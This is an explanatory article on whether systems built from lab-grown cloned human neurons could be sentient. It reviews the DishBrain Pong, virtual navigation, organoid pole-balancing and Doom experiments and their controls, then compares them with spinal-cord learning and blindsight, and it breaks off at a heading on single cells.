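# Could a system built from cloned neurons be sentient, and what evidence would show it?

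## What is a system built from cloned neurons, and what would it be for one to be sentient?

A system built from cloned neurons is a network of living nerve cells grown in a laboratory from a single line of stem cells and connected to a computer. The computer sends the cells electrical pulses, records how they fire, and uses the firing to control something, so far mostly simple games and simulated vehicles. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, sells a self-contained version called the CL1, which cost $35,000 in 2026 (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*). Some groups build these systems to study brain development and disease, and others hope that neurons will compute using far less energy than silicon. Such a system would be sentient if it could have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain.

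### From a skin cell to a neuron

Most cells in an adult body are specialized, and when they divide they make more cells of the same type. In 2007 Takahashi, Tanabe and colleagues, in *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Adult Human Fibroblasts by Defined Factors*, showed that adding four genes could reverse this specialization in human cells. They used viruses to insert the genes into connective-tissue cells from the facial skin of a 36-year-old woman. About 25 days later, some flat colonies resembling human embryonic stem cells appeared, about ten for every 50,000 treated cells. The team transferred these colonies to new dishes, where the cells kept multiplying for at least four months, doubling roughly every two days.

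Cells in this condition are called induced pluripotent stem cells. "Induced" means that scientists caused the condition, and "pluripotent" means that the cells can turn into all the main tissue types of the body. Descendants of the woman's skin cells became, among other things, cartilage, beating heart muscle and neurons. To produce the neurons, Takahashi and colleagues only had to grow the cells on a different supporting layer for two weeks. Some of these neurons had the markers of the type that makes dopamine.

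Laboratories now have more exact methods for growing neurons. For a joint project of Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026, *Embodied Neurocomputation*) used one protocol to steer stem cells towards becoming neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and another to produce neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They froze the young neurons in liquid nitrogen after 30 or 40 days and thawed them as needed. The neurons then matured for another 60 days on a chip at body temperature, while the team replaced half of their nutrient fluid three times a week.

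### What the cloning copies

Neurons from such a line are clones of one another because the line comes from one small colony. In *Reduced calcium levels and accumulation of abnormal insulin granules*, a study that uses stem cells to model a genetic deficiency, the researchers picked colonies by hand three to four weeks after adding the genes and expanded each line from a single colony. The neurons are also clones of the donor. The legal scholar Jackson (2024) uses the word this way in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* when she explains why a patient might one day receive brain tissue grown from their own cells without needing lifelong anti-rejection drugs.

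In either sense, the cells have only their DNA in common, and even that differs slightly. Takahashi and colleagues found that 16 variable stretches of DNA matched completely between the woman's skin cells and the stem cells, but the viruses had inserted the added genes at different places in each colony. A chip can also include cells from outside the cloned line. Some of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues used grew on a bed of human support cells from a commercial supplier.

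A skin cell holds no record of how the donor's neurons connect. On the standard view in neuroscience, her memories and skills depend on the pattern and strength of those connections, and none of the neurons from her brain goes into the dish. The new neurons form their own connections, which depend on where they land, which neurons are nearby and what activity passes through them.

Identical genes do not fully determine how a brain is wired, even in a worm. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and Mitchell (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical roundworms at ages from larva to adult. The overall layout stayed the same, but the connections differed noticeably between animals.

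The worm study also shows what copying a brain would involve. The team used its images to mark the synapses, the contact points between cells, on every neuron, support cell and muscle, producing a map of the connections called a connectome. Someone could try to run such a map as a computer program, which would have the animal's wiring but none of its cells. Cloned neurons in a dish are living cells, but their wiring isn't copied from anyone's brain, so puzzles about uploaded minds, such as whether the copy would be the same person, don't apply. The dish also differs from the "brain in a vat" that the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined in 1981, and that Jackson discusses. Putnam's evil scientist keeps a grown person's brain alive, with its past intact, and feeds it illusions, whereas a dish of cloned neurons doesn't contain the donor's mind, whatever else might go on in it.

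### Sheets, organoids and assembloids

The simplest form of tissue is a monolayer culture, a flat layer of neurons on a surface. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that systems trained on tasks use monolayers more than any other kind of culture. The neurons connect densely, but the layer has nothing like the anatomy of a brain.

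A neural organoid forms when researchers let stem cells clump together in three dimensions. The clump organises itself into tissue with several cell types and some of the layout of a brain region. Researchers can add chemicals to steer it towards a particular region, such as the retina or the cortex. Organoids can mature for months or years, but they have no blood vessels to feed the inner cells, so, Jackson reports, they stop growing at about four millimetres across, the size of a peppercorn. Paşca, Arlotta and colleagues (2022), in *A nomenclature consensus for nervous system organoids and assembloids*, strongly discourage the popular name "mini-brain", which they think misdescribes the tissue and has confused both scientists and the public.

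An assembloid consists of several organoids, or organoids and other tissue, that have grown together and connected. The parts may come from different people or even different species, so an assembloid need not be a clone throughout. Izhiman, Anamala and colleagues (2026), in *Recreating the human brain*, review assembloids that laboratories have built. One team joined cortical tissue to spinal cord tissue and a ball of skeletal muscle, and activity in the cortical tissue travelled through the spinal tissue and made the muscle contract. Another linked sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical organoids to model the pathway that carries bodily sensation to the brain. Coordinated activity in that model depends on a gene required for nociception, the detection and signalling of harmful stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. Izhiman and colleagues add that present assembloids capture only some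 aspects of development, mostly its early stages.

### Connecting the tissue to a computer

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A multielectrode array is a chip whose electrodes can both trigger and record spikes in the neurons on top of it. Zhou and colleagues placed up to 200,000 neurons on a chip with 60 electrodes, or up to about 3,300 neurons per electrode, so the electrodes record only a coarse sample of the network's activity.

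In their experiment, the network steered a simulated agent across a six-by-six grid towards food. At each step, the software worked out whether the smell of the food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. It turned this reading into a pulse rate and delivered the pulses to one group of electrodes, which in the later runs sat in the middle of the chip. It then counted the spikes at three other groups of electrodes, one for each move (forward, turn left, turn right), and moved the agent accordingly. Finally, it scored the result and sent the neurons another burst of stimulation that depended on the score.

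Zhou and colleagues write one such step as y = d(b(e(x))). An encoder e turns the sensor reading x into pulses, the biological network b responds to them, and a decoder d turns the response into the move y. The encoder and decoder stayed fixed throughout a trial, so if the agent's moves came to fit the smell better, b must have changed.

The arrangement is a closed loop, meaning that the neurons' activity changes the stimulation they receive next. In an open loop, their activity doesn't affect the stimulation. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes using a closed loop to have monolayers play the video game Pong. *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem* (Jacobs) describes a closed loop with mouse organoids, whose firing moved a simulated cart to keep a pole upright.

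### Reacting and feeling

Sensitivity means responding to stimuli, including in ways that adapt over time. A shoot that bends towards a window is sensitive to light, whether or not the plant experiences anything.

Phenomenal consciousness is having any experiences at all. As the philosopher Thomas Nagel put it, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. For example, a blue wall looks a certain way to a person who sees it. A camera registers the same light, but presumably the wall doesn't look any way to the camera.

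Some experiences also have valence, a pleasant or unpleasant quality. The pain of a toothache has negative valence, and the comfort of a warm bath has positive valence. The look of a blue wall may have almost none.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad. A dog is sentient if a thorn in its paw can hurt, and it remains sentient during dreamless sleep because it still has that capacity. Anything sentient can be phenomenally conscious, but a phenomenally conscious being need not be sentient, since it might in principle see colours and never mind or enjoy anything. Kataoka, Lee and Sawai (2024), in *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, make the same distinction and assume that organoids, if they could be conscious at all, would reach neutral experience first. If a being's welfare consists only of good and bad experiences,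 an organoid with purely neutral ones has no welfare to protect, though some ethicists hold that even neutral experience matters morally.

A thermostat that learns when a household gets up has sensitivity. It detects the temperature, responds to it and adjusts its responses over the weeks, but hardly anyone thinks it feels the cold. The distinction between sensitivity and feeling is less comfortable to draw for grown tissue. Cells in retinal organoids respond to light, and Paşca and colleagues advise researchers to report that without suggesting that the organoids see. The Pong paper has "sentience" in its title, but Kagan and colleagues define the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions", which amounts to sensitivity.

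It is just as easy to read valence into a system by accident. The software that Zhou and colleagues used adds 2 points when the agent reaches the food and subtracts 0.2 when it hits a wall. Engineers call such a number a reward, but the team defines a favourable outcome as one that is favourable from the designer's point of view. The score is a quantity in the program, and it doesn't show whether any state of the neurons is pleasant or unpleasant.

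### Why the question is hard for tissue in a dish

Each person knows only their own experiences directly and has to infer those of other beings. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying that inference the problem of other minds. It rarely causes trouble between people in practice, because other people say where it hurts, wince and pull away, and have similar bodies and brains. Animals can't describe their experiences, so the evidence comes mostly from their behaviour. If an injured animal takes a painkiller when it has the chance, that is some evidence that it was in pain, because relief would explain the choice. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whom Jackson quotes, adds that nobody can be certain even about human minds, so uncertainty is a poor reason to deny animals basic protection.

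Jackson points out that the painkiller test will not work on an organoid. An organoid has no pain receptors and cannot take or refuse a drug. Most lab-grown tissue sits in an incubator and does nothing an observer could recognise as an action.

The closed-loop systems produce something like behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of sentience than it looks. The simulated agent turns left because an engineer assigned "turn left" to one group of electrodes. If two labels in the decoder were swapped, the same spikes would turn it right. An animal's flinch can't be relabelled this way, because the limb pulls back from the heat whatever anyone calls the movement. The muscle in the motor assembloid does contract, but as far as anyone knows it contracts because activity reaches it down the chain, and there is nothing for it to withdraw from.

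Grown neural tissue separates kinds of evidence for sentience that normally occur together. It consists of the same sort of cells as a human brain, which gives at least some reason to take the question more seriously than for a thermostat, but it lacks nearly everything else people use to judge sentience. Small size alone does not rule sentience out, because bees have tiny brains and, as Jackson notes, appear to solve puzzles and have emotions. She reports wide, though not universal, agreement that the chance of any awareness in existing organoids is extremely low. The reasons she gives are mostly features the tissue lacks, such as a working brainstem, sensory input and a complex enough architecture. None of these is a test that would detect awareness if it were present. Researchers have proposed such tests, but Kataoka and colleagues consider it an open question how to detect any form of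 experience in an organoid. Observers can examine the tissue's structure and electrical activity, but scientists learned to interpret both in humans and animals, whose consciousness they already had other reasons to accept.

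## What have neurons grown in a dish been shown to do?

Neurons grown in a dish can change their firing within minutes in ways that raise the score in a simple game. The best evidence comes from experiments where the neurons can change but the surrounding software stays fixed. The gains are modest, and two teams that looked for lasting improvement found little or none after a break. In other demonstrations, including the one where neurons played the video game Doom, the software also learns, so it is much harder to tell what the neurons contribute.

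### How DishBrain turned Pong into pulses

Kagan and colleagues built DishBrain to test whether a monolayer culture could learn Pong, a game in which the player slides a paddle along one wall of a rectangle to keep a bouncing ball from getting past. The team used human neurons grown from induced pluripotent stem cells and neurons taken from the cortex of mouse embryos, so only the human cultures contained cloned neurons. Most chips held between 800,000 and a million cells.

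Eight electrodes in one area of the chip signalled the ball's position. The electrode used depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose steadily from 4 pulses a second (4 Hz) when the ball was at the far wall to 40 Hz when it reached the paddle's wall. A ball level with the paddle and halfway across would produce about 22 pulses a second near the middle of the sensory area.

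The software counted the spikes in two other regions every 10 milliseconds and moved the paddle up if the first region was more active and down if the second was. Many cultures were naturally more active on one side, which would have kept the paddle at one end, so the software also rescaled the activity in each region towards a common target. Apart from this rescaling, it applied no weights and used no machine learning.

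When the paddle hit the ball, all eight sensory electrodes delivered pulses together at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds, and the game continued. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at 5 Hz and twice the voltage. After a four-second pause, the ball started again in a random direction.

### What the 399 sessions found

The main experiment compared the two kinds of neurons with three controls, over 399 sessions of about 20 minutes.

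| What moved the paddle | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Human neurons (11 cultures) | 138 |
| Mouse neurons (9 cultures) | 101 |
| A chip with nutrient fluid and no cells | 80 |
| Neurons that received no information about the ball | 42 |
| Random noise generated by a computer | 38 |

The main measure was average rally length, the number of times the paddle hit the ball before missing. Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with minutes 6 to 20. Rallies got longer only in the sessions where neurons received information about the ball, and in the later period both human and mouse neurons did better than all three controls. Both also missed the opening serve less often than in the first five minutes. In a separate test, human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, showed no improvement. The neurons' improvement was not just a result of moving the paddle more,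 since computer-generated noise moved it the most without improving performance.

In the first five minutes, however, the human cultures did significantly worse than the fluid, the noise and the mouse neurons, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the early firing may have been maladaptive, or perhaps a kind of exploration. But the human cultures finished above the controls, so recovery can't explain all of their improvement.

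The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, about a dozen per culture, but the significance tests appear to treat every session as a separate data point. If some cultures played better than others, this would make the results look more certain than they are. The team did not randomise the order of the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running, although the team hid the conditions during the final analysis where possible.

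A technical problem in the pilot studies shows how a system like this can appear to learn when it hasn't. The software sometimes counted its own stimulation pulses as spikes. Since those pulses depended on the ball's position, they could have moved the paddle in a useful direction without any help from the cells. The team fixed this by ignoring recordings from the movement regions whenever the system sent a pulse.

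Scores can rise even without cells. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled polymer, improved at Pong once researchers had wired it into the game. They take this as a warning that good controls are needed. The fluid and the kidney cells rule out some non-neural explanations of the DishBrain result, but not every way in which a material might retain a trace of past stimulation. A stronger control would be a drug that stops the connections between neurons from changing but still lets the neurons fire. If scores still rose, something other than ordinary neural learning would have to explain the improvement.

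Kagan and colleagues list Cortical Labs as the affiliation of two of the ten authors, Brett Kagan and Andy Kitchen, and universities or a medical research institute for the rest. The company had an interest in the result, since it later turned DishBrain into a product.

### Which feedback mattered

Kagan and colleagues then ran 486 sessions to find out whether the neurons needed the feedback or only the information about the ball. They tested each condition over three days, with three sessions a day, and compared each culture's performance with what it did at rest.

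The first condition repeated the original feedback. The second removed the pulses that followed hits and replaced the random pulses after a miss with an equal period of silence, after which the ball restarted in a random direction. In the third, neither hits nor misses produced any feedback. After a miss, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and kept moving, while the electrodes continued to signal its position.

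Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly within a session. In the later minutes they outperformed the cultures with silent feedback, which did somewhat better than those with no feedback. So to improve, the cultures needed both information about the ball and input that changed in response to their own firing.

Rally length did not change significantly from day to day in any condition. Cultures seemed to relearn the game each time, and Kagan and colleagues find this unsurprising because cortical neurons are not specialised for long-term memory. On this evidence, DishBrain adapted over minutes but did not develop a lasting skill.

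### The free-energy reasoning

It isn't obvious why random pulses should make a culture play better. A dish of cortical neurons has no hunger for a designer to satisfy, and the team did not supply a reward chemical such as dopamine. They chose the feedback because of the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is one of the paper's authors. According to the theory, any self-organising system that stays separate from its surroundings behaves as though it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. A standard way to write it is

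F = D[q(s), p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the input the system receives, and s is the state of the world that produced it. The function p describes the system's internal model of how inputs and their causes are related, and q(s) is its current estimate of the cause. The term D measures how far that estimate is from the best one the model allows. The last term, −ln p(o), is the "surprise" of the input, which is larger for less probable inputs. It is about 0.7 for an input with a probability of one half and about 4.6 for an input with a probability of one in a hundred. Because D is never negative, F is always at least as large as the surprise, so a system that keeps F low also keeps surprise low.

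A system can do this by improving its estimates or by acting to make its inputs more predictable. In DishBrain, every hit led to the same short pulse and the ball continued on a regular path, whereas a miss led to four seconds of noise. If the theory is right, firing patterns that produce hits should gradually replace those that produce misses. This doesn't require the cells to know that there is a game. "Surprise" and "estimate" refer to quantities in a model and don't imply feeling.

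The cultures improved more when the consequence of a miss was less predictable, which fits this account. Random pulses were the least predictable consequence, silence followed by a random restart was somewhat more predictable, and the ball bouncing on was the most predictable.

Nobody can compute the free energy of a culture directly, because nobody knows what its internal model is, if it has one. Kagan and colleagues used the irregularity of its firing as a stand-in. They divided the electrodes into groups of 50 and calculated the entropy of spiking in windows of 100 milliseconds:

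H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here, p is the probability of a spike. The entropy H is zero if a spike always or never occurs, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as the team had predicted. But it also rose after silent feedback, to a higher level than after the random pulses, even though the cultures learned less with silent feedback. Kagan and colleagues call the evidence supportive but not conclusive.

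The researchers also mention a simpler explanation. Rapid, regular pulses may strengthen whichever connections were recently active, and irregular ones may disrupt them. Patterns of activity that led to hits would then tend to survive, even if the neurons had no internal model. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, partly because the two kinds of feedback differed in voltage, pulse rate and duration as well as predictability. A more direct test would follow every miss with the same number of equally strong pulses, regular for some cultures and irregular for others. If only the cultures given irregular pulses improved, that would suggest predictability was the cause.

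### Finding out whether the neurons did the learning

A trained system can improve because of changes in the neurons, in the encoder that turns the game into pulses, or in the decoder that turns spikes into moves. Experimenters can also raise the score by trying many settings or groups of neurons and keeping those that work. In the main DishBrain experiment, the encoder and decoder followed fixed rules. An algorithm had helped choose the layout of the movement regions during a pilot study, but every culture in the main experiment used the same layout, so the choice of layout can't explain the improvement within a session.

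The virtual navigation experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which neurons steer an agent towards the smell of food, also kept the encoder and decoder fixed during each trial. The feedback resembled DishBrain's, with regular bursts at 100 Hz after a good step and random pulses after any other. Between trials, the team varied the encoder's settings, testing 1,296 combinations of pulse rate, strength, width and timing on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. They then picked 12 combinations with which the neurons consistently did better than both simulated random spikes and replayed spontaneous activity.

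To check that the neurons were responsible, the team tracked how often the agent made the correct move given the smell, over five episodes of 30 steps with two minutes' rest between them. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Runs | Correct moves, first episode | Correct moves, fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39% | 53% |
| The same recordings, with the moves relabelled | 32% | 29% |
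| Worst 1% of settings | 21% | 16% |
| Chip with fluid and no neurons | 7% | 9% |

The result with no neurons shows that the software can't solve the task alone, but it is a weak comparison for learning because it is far below what guessing would score. With hardly any spikes to count, the decoder presumably chose the same move again and again, so any active tissue might have done better, even without learning.

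The relabelling control is more informative. The team took the recordings from the best runs and assigned the three recording regions to the wrong moves, and on average the improvement disappeared. But when the team swapped only "left" and "right", the proportion of correct moves still rose, from 33% to 41%, because the network had mainly improved at timing the "forward" signal and had not come to make all three moves well.

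The way the team chose the runs could explain why the best ones scored above chance. The best 1% of many noisy runs will look good even if nothing in them was learned, and relabelling their moves will then make them look worse. Selection explains the rise over time less easily, although nearly all of that rise came in the last episode. Zhou and colleagues also report that learning reappeared when they used the chosen settings with different cultures in later sessions, which is the right kind of check. The most convincing check would fix the settings in advance, use only new cultures and count every run.

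The neurons also scored 18% to 25% higher than a deep Q-network, a standard type of learning program, that had the same small number of practice steps. The program needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up, and with up to 200 times as much practice it levelled off at around three quarters of the maximum score. The neurons' advantage was in learning from very little practice on a very easy task. Three rules would solve the task (go forward if the smell is ahead, and otherwise turn left or right towards it), and the team deliberately left rule-based programs out of the comparison.

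No laboratory outside Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute took part in this work.

In an October 2026 demonstration, Cortical Labs used neurons on a chip to steer a robot dog towards a target on a simple map, as Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*. Kagan, now the company's chief executive, told Nield that robots are already good at walking and running but struggle to decide where and when to act. This suggests that the neurons chose the direction while ordinary software worked the legs. Nield cites the navigation paper for the virtual version but no paper for the dog, so the demonstration adds a physical body but not much evidence. The team could apply the same controls by running the dog with an empty chip, with replayed spikes and with the directions relabelled, and checking whether it still got better at reaching the target.

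### Organoids with a software coach

Robbins and colleagues gave the software a larger role when they trained mouse organoids to keep a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. They first stimulated individual neurons to learn which ones reliably triggered others. They then used these results to choose two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two whose firing would push the cart. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than 10 seconds in its first 15 minutes, they tried different neurons.

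Each attempt lasted until the pole leaned more than 16 degrees. The software gave no training signals during an attempt. Afterward, it compared the average length of the last five attempts with the average of the last 20. If the five-attempt average was lower, the software could send a burst of pulses to a separate set of neurons. The organoids trained for 15 minutes at a time and then usually rested for 45.

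The experiment compared three training conditions: no bursts, bursts at five randomly chosen neurons, and bursts at a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The algorithm favoured pairs that had preceded improvements. Organoids often went through two or three of these conditions in turn.

The team counted an organoid as proficient if it reached a balancing time of about 20 seconds, a threshold they set using the top 1% of results from the best random controller they simulated. In the December 2024 version of the paper, organoids reached this threshold in 22.8% of training periods with the algorithm's bursts, 4.4% with random bursts and 2.3% with no bursts. The figure was about 45% when the team used the algorithm continuously instead of alternating it with the other conditions.

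*Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), UC Santa Cruz's account of the published study, reports 46% for adaptive training and 4.5% for random training. Judging by the earlier version, the first figure comes from continuous adaptive training and the second from random bursts in the alternating experiments. The fairer comparison is probably 22.8% against 4.4%, still about a fivefold difference.

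While the pole was up, the organoids' responses determined every push, and the rules for translating pulses and spikes did not change. But the algorithm did the trial and error, trying bursts, measuring the results and recording what had worked. The tissue supplied a network that the bursts could shift from one state to another. UC Santa Cruz reports that after 45 minutes' rest, performance had returned to its starting level.

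Random and adaptive training also differed in how many neurons were stimulated, with random bursts going to five and adaptive bursts to two, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the bursts. Stimulating random pairs would be a better control. Another option is to replay the sequence of bursts chosen for one organoid to a second, regardless of how the second is performing. If the second improved just as much, the bursts would help whether or not they responded to the organoid's own performance.

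Unlike the navigation study, this work has only university authors. The chips came from MaxWell Biosystems, a commercial manufacturer that UC Santa Cruz describes as an industry partner.

### When the software is trained as well

In some systems, experimenters don't try to train the neurons. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes this approach, called reservoir computing. The experimenter sends a signal into the tissue, which turns it into a complicated pattern of firing that fades over time. The experimenter then trains a program to interpret the pattern. This is roughly like a person learning to tell from a pond's ripples which of two stones fell in, without the pond learning anything.

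Researchers have used organoids in this way to classify Braille letters, with up to 83% accuracy when they combined the responses of several organoids. The organoids responded differently to different letters, and software learned which response went with which letter. Reliable differences in response are a property of the tissue, but it can produce them without having learned to read. Training the same software directly on the stimulation patterns, and again on recordings from a chip with no cells, would show how much the tissue contributed. If accuracy stayed the same, the organoids would have added nothing to the classification.

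The Doom demonstration is harder to interpret because the software that sends signals to the neurons and the software that reads their activity can both learn. It used the CL1, which Cortical Labs developed from DishBrain and which is also available over the internet, as Schottlender and colleagues describe. In February 2026 the company posted a video of about 200,000 human neurons on a CL1 playing Doom. The character moved through corridors and shot enemies, but clumsily, and it died often, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

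The company's technology chief, David Hogan, says in Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom* that the character shoots if the neurons fire in a specific pattern. This is accurate but leaves out how a pattern comes to trigger shooting. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) looked at the code, which independent researcher Sean Cole wrote. An artificial neural network turns the game screen into stimulation, and a trainable decoder turns spike counts into game actions. Both run on ordinary computers, as does the program that trains them to score better.

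Cole warned that the decoder might learn to play the game by itself. His code includes a switch that replaces the real spikes with zeros or random numbers. Buntz notes that the game still runs in these modes, and he regards it as unproven that the neurons can carry the strategy. But according to Cole's documentation, learning stops completely with zeros or random numbers, and the video used a very simple decoder that only adds up weighted spike counts. His warning was about a more complex version.

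If Cole is right about all of this, it would show that the spikes carry information that the software uses, but not that the neurons learned anything. If a culture responded consistently to each kind of pulse and never changed, the encoder could still learn which pulses produce the spikes that make the character shoot. It would then be using the neurons much as a person uses a keyboard. Replacing the spikes with noise would ruin the performance even though the neurons had learned nothing.

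Cole also reports that scores kept improving after he froze the encoder, which is more relevant. But the decoder could still have been learning then. The decisive test would be to freeze both the encoder and the decoder, let the neurons keep playing with feedback, and check whether they improve more than neurons that play without it.

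## Does reacting or learning show that a system feels anything?

If a culture passed that test and kept getting better at Doom while the encoder and decoder stayed frozen, its neurons would have learned something. This would be weak evidence that the culture felt anything. A spinal cord cut off from the brain can learn to avoid shocks, people can learn about images they report not seeing, and a single cell can learn to ignore a tap. Behavioural evidence of feeling has to come from an ability that none of these examples shows, and such an ability is hard to identify.

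### The dispute over DishBrain's title

The question became a public argument in October 2022, when Kagan and colleagues published the DishBrain paper, whose title said that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". They used "sentience" to mean responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a definition that a learning thermostat arguably also meets.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the experiment robust but its result unsurprising, since networks in the brain also learn by adjusting to their input. In her view, the dishes produced simple circuit responses.

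In March 2023 the journal that had published the paper printed a much sharper letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. In it, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended the negative reaction among scientists and questioned the paper's key claim, that a single layer of cortical neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour. Two scientists wrote the letter, and 28 others commented on the text and signed it.

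The ten DishBrain authors replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They denied trying to create a media buzz and called their use of the word sentience "deflationary and principled". They meant it as a technical term, like "surprise" in the free-energy principle, and had added an explicit definition after comments on an earlier version. They conceded that their introduction had left out relevant earlier work, and suggested that papers in this field include glossaries until researchers agree on a common vocabulary.

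Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, strongly advises against using "sentience" the way the DishBrain paper does. In bioethics, animal law and animal welfare science, the word implies a capacity for pain or pleasure, which is why people in those fields care about sentience.

Kagan and colleagues are right that a definition settles what their claim means, and by their definition the title is true if the Pong results hold up. But most people who see a title never reach the definition, and the word "sentience" has legal weight. Mason and Lavery (2022) point out in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* that the European Union requires its members to pay full regard to animals' welfare because animals are "sentient beings". Someone who knows the word from EU law would take the title to mean that a company had made something that can suffer.

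The technical use of "sentience" is also less separate from consciousness than the reply suggests. Kagan and colleagues trace their vocabulary to a 2020 paper by Friston and two co-authors called *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, and they add that it supports current work testing theories of consciousness. A word that theorists use to explain consciousness is a poor label for responsiveness alone. "Adaptive" would have described the cultures just as well without the ambiguity. Another option is to avoid the word "sentience" altogether, as *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* does because the word has two meanings.

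Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, disagree with Balci and colleagues, whose objection they treat as gatekeeping. They use "sentience" to mean subjective experience. They argue that scientists have to infer experience from behaviour, because nobody can observe another being's experience directly, and should apply the same behavioural standard whatever the system is made of. They complain, for instance, that biologists call it "learning" in an animal but "adaptation" when a slime mould does much the same thing.

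If getting better at Pong is evidence that a dish of neurons has experiences, then similar learning must also count as evidence of experience wherever else it occurs.

### What a spinal cord can learn without a brain

The closest parallel to DishBrain comes from experiments in which researchers cut rats' spinal cords at chest level, so that no nerve signals pass between the brain and the hind legs. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the usual apparatus. The rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and an electrode taped to one paw. When the leg extends, the electrode touches salt water and completes a circuit, and a computer then shocks a leg muscle, which makes the leg bend. Bending lifts the electrode out of the water and stops the shock, so the setup is a closed loop in the same sense as DishBrain.

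A second rat, called the yoked rat, gets a shock whenever the first one does, regardless of where its own leg is. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024), a review by the laboratory that did much of this work, reports that the first rat holds its leg up for longer and longer, and so gets fewer shocks. The yoked rat's leg jerks at each shock, but the rat never begins to hold it up. Both rats get the same shocks, so the difference must come from the link between the shock and the position of the leg. The DishBrain experiments had no yoked cultures, so the evidence for learning from consequences is better for the cut spinal cord than for the neurons in the dish.

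The learning lasts. When the team later gave both groups shocks that depended on leg position, the trained rats relearned faster than rats with no earlier shocks, and the yoked rats failed to learn at all. Six minutes of uncontrollable shock was enough to block learning a day later, even when the team had shocked the other leg or the tail. Psychologists call a similar effect in intact animals learned helplessness and compare it to despair. The effect also occurs in a cut spinal cord, and naltrexone temporarily reverses it in both cases.

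In a 2024 study described in RIKEN's *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, Aya Takeoka and colleagues used mice and the same yoked design to find some of the cells responsible. The experimental legs learned to stay up within ten minutes, and the effect was still there the next day. Disabling one group of neurons in the upper part of the cord prevented the learning. After training, silencing another group lower down made the cord behave as though it had never learned.

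RIKEN explains the result by saying that the cord links an "unpleasant feeling" with the position of the leg. The experiment shows only that the cord links electrical stimulation with the position of the leg. The feeling is an assumption that comes naturally to anyone who imagines being the mouse.

Some of the lasting effect of training is outside the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues trained rats for 30 minutes and then removed the part of the cord that had done the learning. The leg still held its raised position because training had strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle.

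People with this kind of injury report no sensation below it, but their reports can't show whether the lower cord itself feels anything, because they come from the brain, which no longer receives signals from that part of the cord. The case against sentience in the cord rests on broader evidence that consciousness depends on the brain. Mason and Lavery note that damage outside the brain doesn't impair consciousness in humans, and Birch thinks current evidence doesn't make it reasonable to hold that a spinal cord could be sentient by itself. Someone could still consistently infer feeling from learned avoidance, but they would have to accept that a paralysed patient's body may contain a second subject that suffers.

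### Learning without awareness in people

Human cases help because people can say what they experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, a condition called blindsight. In the studies that Mason and Lavery review, such people do better than chance at reaching around obstacles, telling which way something is moving and identifying facial expressions, even though they insist that they are guessing. They can also learn that a particular image comes before a shock while reporting that they see no image. Researchers get the same kind of learning in people with normal sight by flashing a picture and immediately covering it with another.

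The main worry about these studies is that subjects may have had faint experiences that they were unwilling to report or quickly forgot. In at least one experiment with hidden pictures of money, subjects showed signs of having noticed something, and some other results have failed to replicate. But many such errors would be needed to explain away the whole literature, because it covers brain damage, sleep and several ways of hiding a stimulus.

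A more serious limit is that everyone in these experiments was conscious. A blindsighted person is awake, understands the instructions and feels the shock, even if they are never aware of the image that predicts it. So the studies show that a person can respond to something without experiencing it, but not that a system with no experiences at all could respond the same way, as a sceptic about the dish would claim. The cut spinal cord is better evidence for that claim, even though it can't report anything.

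Blindsight also offers a clue about what experience might add. People with blindsight open their fingers to the right width when they reach for an object in the blind area, but not if they have to wait two seconds after the object disappears. The same happens with obstacles, and with touch in people who have lost conscious feeling in part of the body. Perhaps holding a stimulus in mind after it has gone requires awareness of it. Mason and Lavery think this idea is promising but still too unsettled to use as a basis for animal tests.

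### Single cells

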